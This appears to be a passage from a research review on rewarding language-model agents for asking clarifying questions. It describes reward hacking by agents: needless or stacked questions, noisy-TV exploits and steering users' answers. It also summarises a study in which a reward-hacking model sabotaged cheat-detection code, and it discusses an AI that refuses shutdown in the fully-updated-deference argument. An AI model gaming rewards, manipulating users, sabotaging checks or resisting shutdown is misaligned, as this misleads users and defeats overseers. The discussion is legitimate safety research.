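| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Prompting made the model ask more questions, but not selectively. DialogGRPO made the model both ask more and be selective about when to ask. It led to far fewer needless questions than the main CIGAsk model asked, though the two were tested on different requests.

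The model probably learned when not to ask from example conversations that ended in an answer, since imitation alone brought needless questions down to 6.4%. The penalty for wasted turns may not be the reason. Zhang and colleagues say that comparing possible questions discourages the model from asking when all of them would reveal little, but their formula doesn't do this. It trains the model on each proposed question with a positive weight of exp(advantage/β), where β is a constant. If all the questions are equally useless, each has an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1, so the model still learns to ask them.

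The researchers don't report the value of λ or test the effect of removing only λ. Training without the whole second part of the reward, which includes λ, lowered the score of the final answers from 0.64 to 0.58 when the purpose was unclear, but this test can't separate the effect of the λ penalty from that of looking ahead.

### Paying only when the answer is right

Another way to discourage pointless questions is to pay for them only if the agent then succeeds. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, give a fixed reward S for a correct final answer. If the agent asked n questions, with n at least 1, a correct answer also earns

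Question reward = S × (N − n)/(N − 1) × H

where N is the maximum number of questions and H is a judge's rating of their helpfulness, from 0 to 1. With N at 5, one question keeps the full rating, two keep 75% of it and five earn nothing. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good the questions were.

This prevents an agent from collecting reward for questions while failing at the task, as the agent in the cooking games seems to have done, but it doesn't remove the incentive to ask. A correct answer earns S without a question and 1.5S after one question that the judge rates at 0.5. Chen and colleagues say that the design rewards direct answers to clear requests, but a correct answer earns more after any question rated above zero. With a rating of 0.5, the agent would gain by asking even if the question lowered its chance of success from 90% to 65%.

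The results are consistent with some over-asking. On Abg-CoQA, the set of questions about short passages, the trained model asked for clarification on 49.5% of ambiguous questions and 29.5% of clear ones, compared with 15.4% and 4.4% for GPT-4o. The trained model chose correctly between asking and answering more often overall (60.0% against 55.5%, giving both kinds of question equal weight), but it also asked many more needless questions.

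Reducing the reward for later questions limited repetition. On mathematics problems with missing information, the model trained with the full reward reached 32.7% accuracy and averaged 1.80 turns per conversation. Removing the reduction for later questions raised the average to 2.63 turns. Removing the judge's rating instead made the model answer too early, and accuracy fell to 25.1%.

The main drawback is that a good question gets no reward if a later step fails, as in the "honorable failures" that InfoPO is meant to reward. When every rollout in a group fails, the agent learns nothing from its better questions.

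Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by first training the model on 4,000 examples of reasoning interrupted by questions. The model could then ask questions, but it answered only 9.7% of the mathematics problems correctly with a simulated user. They used groups of eight rollouts, and at that success rate at least 44% of groups would contain no correct answer. Reinforcement learning still raised accuracy to 32.7%, so the remaining groups evidently provided enough signal. An agent that almost never finishes its task would have much less to learn from.

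Eight members of the research group also talked to the trained model and to other models about mathematics problems with missing information, making about 500 comparisons. They preferred the trained model 52% of the time and the original reasoning model 20% of the time, and the rest were ties. Every problem needed a question, so the comparisons didn't measure how they would have felt about unnecessary ones.

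### Searching too much or too little

Agents that use search engines make similar mistakes. Lin, Chen and colleagues (*AdaSearch*, 2025) tested Search-R1, an agent trained with only the outcome reward, and found that the 7B version searched on every question, including the 27.6% it could have answered from memory. This reward gives an agent no incentive to skip unnecessary searches.

To discourage unnecessary searches, the researchers trained a 3B model with a reward of 1 minus 0.05 per search for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model then searched too little, and when it relied on memory, it was right only about 36% of the time. The table shows two of the trade-offs, with accuracy averaged over seven question sets.

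| Training, Qwen2.5-3B | Correct answers | Knew the answer when it didn't search |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | Almost always searched |
| Penalty for each search | 33.2% | 36.1% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 45.1% |

A penalty of 0.05 is too small to justify this loss of accuracy. Even with the penalty, Search-R1 would have earned a higher average reward unless it made more than about 2.6 searches per correct answer, and the limit was three. The penalty was therefore only part of the problem, because the model also failed to learn the best policy for that penalty.

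GRPO's normalisation may be one reason, since it magnifies even a small search penalty when every rollout in a group is correct. Easy questions then strongly train the model not to search, and it may also avoid searching on harder ones.

AdaSearch separates learning to answer from learning when to search. It first trains the model to answer both from memory and with a search engine, rewarding only correct answers. It then has the model answer each training question from memory several times, and labels the question as not needing a search if at least half of these answers are right. A second round of training rewards the model for predicting this label after some reasoning. In use, the model first decides whether it needs to search, then either answers or starts searching.

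The method made 34–38% fewer searches than Search-R1 and was about two percentage points less accurate. It did better on both measures in the table than the model with the search penalty. It has no explicit penalty for searching, but the 50% threshold has a similar effect. When Lin and colleagues raised the threshold well above 50%, the model searched more and answered more questions correctly.

AdaSearch's threshold is only a rough substitute for the value of information because it ignores how much a search would help. Under AdaSearch, the model should search if it is right 45% of the time from memory, even if searching leaves its success rate at 45%. It should not search if it is right 55% of the time from memory, even if searching would raise that to 95%. Comparing the two success rates would handle both cases, and the first stage of training already produces answers with and without search.

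### Whose patience?

None of these methods measures how much a question burdens a real user. The designers chose the penalties, sometimes by trying several and keeping the one that gave the best test results. That is a reasonable way to choose a training setting, but the agent learns little from the resulting penalty about how much a particular person minds being asked. A question bonus also changes the effective penalty, because the agent responds to the penalty minus the bonus, c − b.

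It is easier to set a penalty for a search than for a question, since the company running the agent can measure how much computing a search uses and how long it takes. A question takes the user's time and attention, and how much that matters to the user depends on the situation. Berant and colleagues give the example of a user who might normally dislike long conversations but, while driving, would find a long list of answers worse. A second question may also annoy the user more than the first, but most of these rewards apply the same penalty to both.

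As with a question bonus, the harm from a wrong question penalty is limited if the agent otherwise chooses well. The loss on each decision can't exceed the difference between the assumed penalty and the correct one. If the agent assumes a penalty of 0.1 but the correct penalty for this user is 0.6, asking about the Italian restaurant leaves the user only 0.1 worse off than a guess would. The losses can still add up if the agent repeats the mistake in every conversation.

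A designer could let users choose how often the assistant asks, which would work well with a model that takes the penalty for asking as an input. But many users won't change the setting, and a single setting can't distinguish a routine booking from an anniversary dinner. Berant and colleagues suggest estimating the penalties from users' preferences or feedback, but leave this to future work. Zhang and colleagues recommend adjusting how often the agent asks to suit each application. Both approaches still require someone to find out how much of a burden the questions are to the people who answer them.

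## How do agents exploit rewards for asking, and what stops them?

An agent exploits a reward for asking when it can earn more reward without becoming more useful to the user. How it does this depends on whether the reward counts questions, measures how much an answer surprises or influences the agent, reflects a judge's preferences, or relies on a simulated user who behaves unlike a person. The table gives an earlier example of each, with a remedy that researchers tried in that system or a similar one.

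| What the reward depends on | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The number of questions | The agent seems to have kept asking about new objects in a cooking game, which it never finished | Reward questions only if the final answer is right |
| How much a reply changes the next action | With this reward always at full weight, generic questions became much more common and conversations grew longer | Let the task outcome dominate when it separates good rollouts from bad (Kong and colleagues) |
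| A judge's grade | Questions grew steadily longer | Combine several grades, starting with a check for redundancy |
| A simulated user | The teacher pushed agreeable pupils towards one learning style | Compare the inferred style with the true one |

### A reward model with a taste for questions

An agent can learn to ask too much even if nobody has set out to reward questions. Many assistants train against a preference reward model, a network that learns from pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one. It gives each reply a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts which reply a person would choose:

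P(first reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model this way to act as a counsellor. Their reward model learned from about 30,000 examples based on the judgments of clinical psychologists. The policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote the next reply in an existing conversation. Training it for 200 steps with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation raised its score.

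MindEval measured quality separately by having one language model play a patient and another rate the counsellor from 1 to 6. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval rating peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

The policy's new habits included stacking several questions in one message and offering a menu of options. In one conversation, the client said they had met their wife after her dentist's appointment and had ice cream. The trained counsellor misread this as the couple's first date, asked what she had been like, and then asked whether the client would rather talk about their family or something else. By the end of training, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 faults that the researchers eventually identified, and the average reply showed more than four. About 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start.

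Baldo and colleagues point out that a stacked question does little harm on its own but becomes a problem when it appears in every conversation. The psychologists may have judged replies with several questions to be more thorough when comparing replies one at a time, though the paper doesn't test this. If an extra question raises the score even slightly in most contexts, GRPO will reinforce it in most groups, turning a mild preference into a fixed habit.

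### Why longer training conversations didn't help

Repetition across replies can't be detected from a single reply, so an obvious remedy is to train on whole conversations. A reward model given three earlier replies that start with "Okay" might score a fourth one lower.

Baldo and colleagues tried this by having a simulated patient answer the counsellor. The counsellor wrote up to four replies per rollout. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the rollout's reward was the average of those scores. MindEval ratings again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. The counsellor still stacked questions and offered menus of options.

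The averaging probably explains much of this. The same reward model still scored each reply, so a habit that raised the score of one reply raised the scores of all four. The reward did not measure whether the patient was better off at the end. CollabLLM also simulated future turns of the conversation, but its score included task success and a penalty for length.

### Penalties written during training

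The proposed remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties as the bad habits appear. Every five training steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 groups. It is also given their scores and told which ones training is about to reinforce. It looks for a fault that the reward model seems to be rewarding and describes it in a sentence or two, so that a judge could recognise it in a single reply.

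A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two groups, and a second check rejects it if an existing penalty already covers the same behaviour. At most one new penalty enters the list each time. A smaller model then checks every rollout against the whole list, and the reward becomes

Reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The program drops a penalty once the sampled rollouts no longer trigger it. All this runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for new penalties.

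In the counselling run, the penalty for stacked questions began at step 37 and the one for menus of options at step 97. Rare faults disappeared within a few steps. The most common ones became much less frequent but never went away, and their penalties stayed on the list. For example, in the ice cream conversation, the counsellor trained with penalties still offered a choice between two options when it asked whether it was "a special place, or just a spontaneous thing".

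Baldo and colleagues also trained a story writer, using a reward model based on readers' preferences and a benchmark that scores stories from 0 to 100. The late figures in the table are averages over steps 150 to 200.

| Training | Reward model's score, late | Benchmark, best point | Benchmark, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
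| Stories, reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties lowered the reward model's score by 8% in counselling and 10% in story writing, while quality rose on both benchmarks, so choosing a model by that score alone would have meant picking the worse one in both cases.

Simply stopping the ordinary counselling run at its best point would have closed 0.30 of the 0.45-point late gap, provided the designer had a trustworthy benchmark for deciding when to stop. About half of the late gap comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid formulas, the same qualities the penalties target. The other four criteria improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points, so the benefit wasn't only stylistic.

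GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patients and judged the results, which could have favoured Dynalize. Two other models rated the same conversations and found gaps of 0.46 and 0.64, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the result. But because all the patients and judges were language models, the experiment can't show whether real clients would have felt better understood.

### Correcting the reward model

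A possibly simpler fix for a systematic flaw in the reward model is to retrain it. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs, each comparing a highly scored reply with no known faults to a reply with at least one. They added these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model, and used it to train a new counsellor.

The new counsellor's MindEval ratings also rose and then fell. The paper describes the new faults as mostly different from the old ones, but both sets included stacked questions and multiple-choice questions. The new reward model still favoured these, despite thousands of examples chosen partly to remove that preference. It also favoured an opposite fault, ending a conversation with a curt reply such as "Night."

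Accuracy on the reward model's own test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. That test uses existing replies, while a policy in training searches for new replies that score well, so a reward model can be accurate on the test and still be easy to exploit.

Evolving penalties can't catch a fault until it has appeared in several rollouts, and checking every rollout takes extra computation. A penalty learned in one setting also may not suit another. In counselling, a menu of options makes the client do the counsellor's work, but for the Italian request, "The one on the corner or the one by the station?" is probably the best question the assistant could ask. A penalty copied from the counselling run might discourage it.

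### The noisy TV

Rewards for surprise have a different weakness, which researchers on curiosity in game-playing agents call the noisy TV problem. Suppose an agent explores a maze and earns a reward whenever a helper model fails to predict what the agent sees next. Corridors soon become predictable and stop earning it rewards, so it moves on to new ones. But if the maze contains a television showing random static, the helper model can never predict the next picture, and the agent can stand in front of the screen and collect rewards indefinitely.

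Burda, Edwards and colleagues discussed the problem in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). Their helper predicts the result of a fixed calculation on the current picture, rather than predicting the next picture. The calculation involves no chance, so the helper can in principle learn it, and it makes smaller errors as a kind of picture becomes familiar.

An agent rewarded for surprising answers can exploit the reward by asking questions whose answers are unpredictable but useless. Suppose a booking assistant says, "Think of a number from 1 to 1,000. What is it?" If every number is equally likely, the surprise is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Learning which of two equally likely Italian restaurants the user means brings only 0.69 nats. The useless question therefore earns about ten times as much, and the assistant can ask it again on the next turn for the same reward.

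Some measures of information gain avoid this flaw. A reward based on the probability of the correct restaurant gives nothing for the number, because the number doesn't help identify the restaurant. The agent can still earn InfoPO's reward by repeating the number back to the user. As with a question bonus, a penalty for asking removes the incentive only if it is larger than the reward.

### Penalising repetition instead of rewarding novelty

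One way to avoid the noisy TV problem is to penalize repeated observations without rewarding new ones, so the agent has no reason to watch static. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. Their agent loses 1/40 of the reward for success whenever its next observation exactly matches an earlier one from the same attempt.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld, the household tasks in which Wang's agents learned to stay still and predict correctly. ALFWorld responds to every impossible action with "Nothing happens." The first such failure in an attempt carries no penalty because the message is new, but each later one is penalized. An agent that spent all 50 steps on impossible actions would lose about 1.2 times the reward for success.

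In the cleanest comparison, the researchers trained two agents with PPO for 100 steps, with identical settings apart from the penalty.

| On household layouts not seen in training | No penalty | Penalty of 1/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Target object found | 64.8% | 85.9% |

This comes from one training run of each version, but the gap is large and the change in behaviour fits the explanation. A penalty of 1/10 of the success reward destabilised training, while a penalty of 1/100 made no difference. These values apply to PPO. With GRPO's normalisation, even the smallest could dominate a group in which every attempt fails.

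The penalty does less when an agent can fail without repeating itself. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, 41% of steps were repetitive, only slightly below the 43% under GiGPO, a rival training method. When the fully trained agent failed on ALFWorld, it mostly kept finding new observations until it ran out of steps. A question-asking agent could likewise avoid repeating itself by moving on to another irrelevant topic, as the agent in the cooking games apparently did.

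Exact matching would also work badly in conversation. Dupty and colleagues say that it may miss near-duplicates but never penalises a new observation. That is reasonable for ALFWorld's fixed messages, but a user may answer "Yes" to two different questions, and exact matching would penalise the second "Yes" even though it can be just as informative as the first. It would also miss a repeated question if the user worded the second answer differently. The researchers suggest comparing meanings where replies are free-form. For questions to people, the program would need to compare the question and answer together.

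### What simulated users put up with

A simulated user can make a bad questioning habit look harmless. Zhou and colleagues compared simulators with 451 people. When GPT-4o played the customer, it was polite in 49.0% of its turns, while people were polite in 15.3%. Short turns made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's. People sometimes told the agent that its behaviour was ridiculous, while GPT-4o more often tried a different approach (19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people).

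The simulated users are patient with questions, and they also rate the agent too favorably. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the rating scale, and it overestimated their willingness to use the agent again. Such ratings would give an agent trained on them little signal that its questions were becoming tiresome.

The outcome reward isn't a perfect safeguard here either. Of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures in the same study, people judged 70.6% successful. They judged a third of its successes to be failures or only partly successful. τ-bench checks whether the final database matches an expected state, which can differ from whether the customer got what they wanted.

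Results also depend on the choice of simulator. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. The agent's success rates on these tasks with a simulated user were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so they averaged 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%.

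The averages are close, but the gaps are larger when tasks are grouped by difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Some of this is chance, because five simulated runs per task measure its difficulty only roughly. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). A question that works well with one group may therefore work less well with another, and testing with a single simulated user can't show this.

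### Changing the simulator

Testing an agent with a user simulator it wasn't trained with can expose habits that work only with the training simulator. Kong and colleagues trained their InfoPO agent with GPT-4o-mini as the user and tested it with GPT-4.1. Its average score rose slightly on all three benchmarks, with the largest gain on τ²-Bench, from 0.173 to 0.215, so the agent hadn't merely learned the quirks of GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4.1 also made fewer mistakes as a customer, and the test didn't include a less cooperative user.

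*Not Every User Says It All* replaced up to 40% of the sentences in the user's replies with a marker meaning "inaudible". A Qwen3.5-4B agent trained with clear users succeeded in 53.9% of τ²-Bench's retail tasks when the user was clear and 41.2% when 40% of sentences were missing. Agents trained with missing sentences did no better under those conditions (39.2% and 40.2%) and did worse with clear users, so adding difficult users to training is evidently not enough by itself.

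The timing of a question mattered more. The researchers took 150 conversations at points where an important detail seemed to have been lost and tried several continuations. Asking the user to repeat the reply at that point recovered 41% of the benefit of having heard it properly, or 25% in the cases that passed a later check. Asking after every gap recovered only 12%. A reward for the number of clarifying questions would have favoured asking after every gap, even though it was less effective.

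In the paper's own method, the agent writes down what it needs, what is missing and what it has tried, and training compares turns from different rollouts that reached the same situation. This comparison credits a question for what happened next without rewarding the agent just for asking. It did help on booking tasks with 40% of sentences missing, where a 2-billion-parameter agent trained this way succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% for GRPO.

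### Trials with people

Few tests have used real users, and the small ones have had mixed results. *UserRL* (2025), which introduced the training method that InfoPO was compared with, had five computer science students play the user in two guessing games. It reports that models tended to do better with the students than with the simulator, partly because the students dropped hints despite instructions not to give away the answer. People can therefore be more helpful than a simulator, as well as less patient.

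In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), an agent that searches for objects and can ask about them completed 27 of 50 tasks with a human user and 29 with a simulated one. The human's replies averaged 4.3 words and the simulator's 30.2. Most of the extra failures came when the short reply didn't distinguish the target from similar objects. The two-task difference is too small to mean much, but the results suggest that an agent trained on long answers can cope with brief ones.

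The best evidence comes from M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They trained Qwen3-8B to ask questions about a picture before describing it for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details in each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the agent asked. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the agent's final description.

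This design makes several of the usual exploits difficult. The agent gets no bonus for asking, and the program fixed the number of questions during training, so the agent couldn't earn more by prolonging the conversation. An irrelevant question wastes a turn. With a patient simulated user, the trained agent recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, compared with 27.7% before training. When neither version could ask questions, they recovered about the same share (13.6% and 14.8%), so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

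When the number of questions was fixed, the trained agents' questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the original model's, which is a possible sign of exploitation. Because the length of each question wasn't limited, the agents may have learned to pack more into each one, much as the counsellor stacked its questions. The extra words could also just make the questions clearer.

M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered trial with 76 people and 456 sessions. Each participant saw a target picture, wrote a request for it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. They did this three times with the trained agent and three times with the original model. With the trained agent, their pictures matched the targets significantly better, and they answered significantly fewer questions and spent less time overall, even though the agent had asked longer questions in simulation.

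The trial is good evidence that skill at asking can carry over from simulated users to real ones. It doesn't show that the agent knows when to stop, because both versions kept asking until the participant wanted to stop. In simulation, trained agents that could choose when to stop did so too early, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details than with a fixed number of questions. With impatient users, the agent trained with an impatient simulated user recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the 69.1% for the agent trained with a patient one.

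### Does learned hacking spread?

An agent that learns to exploit one reward might become less trustworthy in other ways. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, is the best-known evidence. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented this other misbehavior, although the model continued to cheat.

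The study did not test rewards for asking questions, and its result may not apply to them, because the model had learned about its tricks as ways of cheating. An assistant that asks two questions when one would do has much less reason to treat this as breaking a rule.

Baldo and colleagues found a milder kind of spread. Their story-writing model reasoned privately before each story, and the reward model scored only the story. The share of reasoning passages that named the online forum the prompts came from still rose from 1% to 59% during training. Because the reasoning influences the story, training on the story's score can change both. Developers read such reasoning to check what a model is doing, and repetitive formulas could make it less informative.

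These were verbal habits within a single task, much less serious than sabotage. To test whether question rewards have wider effects, researchers could train one agent with a question bonus and one without, then compare their honesty and rule-following on tasks where neither has anything to ask.

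## Should an agent be paid to ask, or be left uncertain about the goal?

Researchers in AI alignment have proposed an agent that needs no reward for asking. Its goal is to serve the user, but it starts out unsure what the user wants, so it asks whenever the answer is worth more than the trouble of asking.

### One reward for two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the standard model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these as it watches the human.

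For the Italian request, θ is the restaurant the user means. The user's time counts in the shared reward, so each question lowers the robot's reward by c too, and the robot asks when c is below 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, so the designer doesn't have to add separate objectives for either.

The same calculation applies to an agent trained on the outcome reward with a realistic penalty for asking. If the simulated user's goal varies between training conversations and stays hidden from the agent, the policy that earns the most reward in training is also the robot's best policy in an assistance game with that user. The disagreement is over the bonus for asking, which doesn't belong in the shared reward because the user gains nothing from merely being asked a question.

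Treating the human as a player also allows for people who adapt their behaviour to what the robot will conclude. In one example, the human makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Without the robot, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would respond to that choice by making 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 to send a better signal and gains 4.1 from the robot's work.

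### Which questions, and when

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares this agent with a system that has two separate parts, one that works out what the user wants and another that acts on the result. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah attributed the advantages of assistance to doing both jobs together.

In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and out of reach. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes it first, asks Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finishes the pie. A two-part system that has to finish learning the goal before it starts to act can't form this plan.

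The combined agent also leaves out questions whose answers won't affect what it does. A household robot that aims only to learn Alice's preferences might reasonably ask when she eats dinner, but it might also ask what colour she would paint her house and where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars, because each answer reveals something about her preferences. An agent that also considers its likely actions can put off the question about aliens until their arrival seems likely. An information reward based on Alice's preferences would encourage that question along with the useful ones.

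A question bonus can also lead the agent to ask at a bad time. With discounting, a bonus is worth more the sooner the agent receives it, which favours asking now over waiting until the user is free.

Shah's robot can also learn without asking. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl. But as he says, the paper is about how optimal agents behave and doesn't consider how to build them. An agent trained on outcomes could learn the same habits if its training included users who were sometimes busy and questions that were sometimes irrelevant.

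### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) reverses the usual arrangement by penalising the agent for requesting information. The agent earns a reward for each action but sees it only if it incurs a query cost c. It aims to maximise the sum of all its rewards, seen and unseen, minus its total query costs. The best agent therefore queries when it expects the information to raise its later rewards by more than c.

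An answer is worth more when it informs more choices. If c is 0.6, the agent shouldn't ask which Italian restaurant the user means for a single booking, since the answer is worth only 0.5. If the same answer will settle two bookings, it is worth 1, and the agent should ask. Krueger and colleagues show that an agent facing the same options for a fixed number of rounds should query for a while and then stop for good, because later answers can be used in fewer rounds.

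The value of a query also depends on what the agent can still change. In the "long-Y" problem, the agent passes through a row of states it can't avoid and then chooses between two branches. Only the two states at the ends of the branches are worth a query. In the "Early Fork" problem from *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018), the agent should query everywhere, because every reward is relevant to its first choice.

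An agent that considers only one question at a time can ask too little, even when its beliefs are accurate. One reply seldom changes which option looks best, so the agent assigns it little or no value and stops early. For the user who goes to the same restaurant 90% of the time and whose replies are right 80% of the time, a single reply never changes the booking, so it is worth nothing. But the agent could check a surprising reply with a second question. If both replies name the other restaurant and their errors are independent, the probability of the usual one falls to 36%, and the agent changes the booking. Being able to ask twice is worth 0.028 and takes 1.26 questions on average, so the agent should start asking if c is below about 0.022.

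Planning this far ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of possible beliefs grows as n²ᴷ for K options over n rounds. Krueger and colleagues therefore use a rule of thumb. The agent estimates how many queries it would take to change its decision, then compares their total cost with the expected loss from committing now. This rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it was more robust to changes in the query cost.

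### When the agent is wrongly sure

The best argument for a bonus is that the agent's beliefs may be wrong. Suppose the user is equally likely to mean either of the two Italian restaurants, but the agent is 99% sure that the user means the one on the corner. The agent calculates that the answer is worth only 0.01, so with c at 0.05 it books without asking, although the answer is really worth 0.5.

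A bonus b above 0.04 corrects this, because it brings the effective penalty for asking, c − b, below 0.01. But the agent then also asks when it is justifiably 99% sure. The table shows the average value to the user, which includes the penalty c but not the bonus.

| How often the agent's 99% guess is right | Books at once | Asks first | Change due to the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.95 | +0.45 |
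| 99% | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.04 |

If the agent can't tell these cases apart, the bonus helps on balance when the agent's guess has only a 50% chance of being right in more than about 8% of them. At 8%, the guesses it rates as 99% certain are right about 95% of the time, so a question with a penalty of 0.05 breaks even.

So a bonus can be worthwhile even if overconfidence is fairly rare. But the designer has to know how overconfident the agent is to choose the bonus's size. If the agent were 99.9% sure, the bonus would have to exceed 0.049. If it were completely sure, only a bonus larger than c would make it ask, and that would also give every worthless question a net reward.

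Better calibration deals with the cause. A designer can test the agent on conversations where the right answer is known and count how often its 99% guesses are correct. If they are right half the time, the agent should treat them as even odds, and it will then ask without a bonus. Correcting the average isn't enough if some of the 99% guesses are coin flips and the rest are safe. If a fifth are coin flips, for example, the average accuracy is 89%, so the agent asks every time, which raises the value to the user by 0.058 per conversation. If the agent could pick out the coin flips and ask only then, it would raise the value by 0.09.

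Potential-based shaping wouldn't change the behavior of an agent that plans from the wrong probabilities, because it doesn't change which policy looks best to the agent. During trial-and-error training, the outcome reward alone can correct overconfidence if the agent sometimes tries asking, since half of those bookings fail. Neither remedy guarantees good judgment about kinds of request missing from training.

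### When the agent stops deferring

An agent that asks only because it is uncertain will stop asking once it is certain. This is harmless if it has learned the right goal, but it can also become certain of a wrong one. Suppose the user means an Italian restaurant that opened last week, but the agent's list of possible goals contains only two older ones, one on the corner and one near the station. The agent asks which of the two the user means, and the user, in a hurry, says, "The station, I suppose." The agent gave the new restaurant a probability of zero from the start, and Bayes's rule can never raise it above zero. If the user then objects, the agent can only switch to the restaurant on the corner.

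The same problem is more serious in a powerful agent that people may need to switch off. Critics call it the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that considers three goals equally likely: making blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer rushes to the off-switch, so the AI rules out that goal. If it guesses between the other two, it has a 50% chance of being right, and if it makes half of each, it gets half the possible value. It therefore does better to let people switch it off if it expects them to achieve more than half the possible value themselves. The argument for deference gets stronger as the number of possible goals grows, because a guess is less likely to be right.

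The critics point out that the AI could instead refuse to be switched off, find out which goal is right, and then pursue it, which it would judge better than deferring. In the article's dark version of the story, the AI asks people for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. An agent can therefore ask a relevant question and use the answer without being willing to accept correction.

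Defenders of goal uncertainty can reply that if the agent's list of possible goals includes the true one and the agent interprets people correctly, it will resist being switched off only when resisting serves them. That seems right, but designers must then write the list and the rules of interpretation correctly, and the off-switch is supposed to protect people from mistakes in both. A question bonus doesn't solve this either, because it can keep the agent asking after it is certain but doesn't make it act on an answer that its beliefs rule out.

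### When the agent misreads the person

The uncertain agent also needs an accurate model of how people's words and actions reflect what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) notes that most work assumes people choose roughly what is best for them, an assumption that can fail when they are still discovering what they like. Someone new in town might go to the corner restaurant twice because they haven't tried the other one. An agent that treats those visits as a settled preference will keep booking that restaurant. Asking may not help, because the person doesn't know the answer yet.

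The standard model also assumes that both players know the agent's starting probabilities. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, either player can then work out what the agent believes, and the human's best action depends on that belief. Real users can't see an assistant's probabilities. If they wrongly think the assistant remembers which restaurant they like, they may leave out that detail even though the assistant needs it.

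In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues identify modelling users accurately and choosing good actions under uncertainty as the two main obstacles to using assistance games in complex settings. Earlier experiments had around ten possible goals or fewer, while theirs has about 10⁴⁰⁰. A more recent paper, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. These results make the approach more practical, but a larger space of goals doesn't by itself make the user model more accurate.

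### Gaining by steering the answer

If an agent's reward depends on what the user says, it may gain by influencing the reply. Suppose users are equally likely to want the restaurant by the station or the one on the corner, but the booking system always works for the first and only half the time for the second. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it books the restaurant the user names.

With an open question, the agent earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average. If every user is agreeable enough to say yes to "You mean the one by the station, right?", the agent can earn 1 every time by asking it. But only half the users wanted that restaurant, so the real value to them falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The teacher that pushed pupils towards one learning style gained similarly from its certainty reward.

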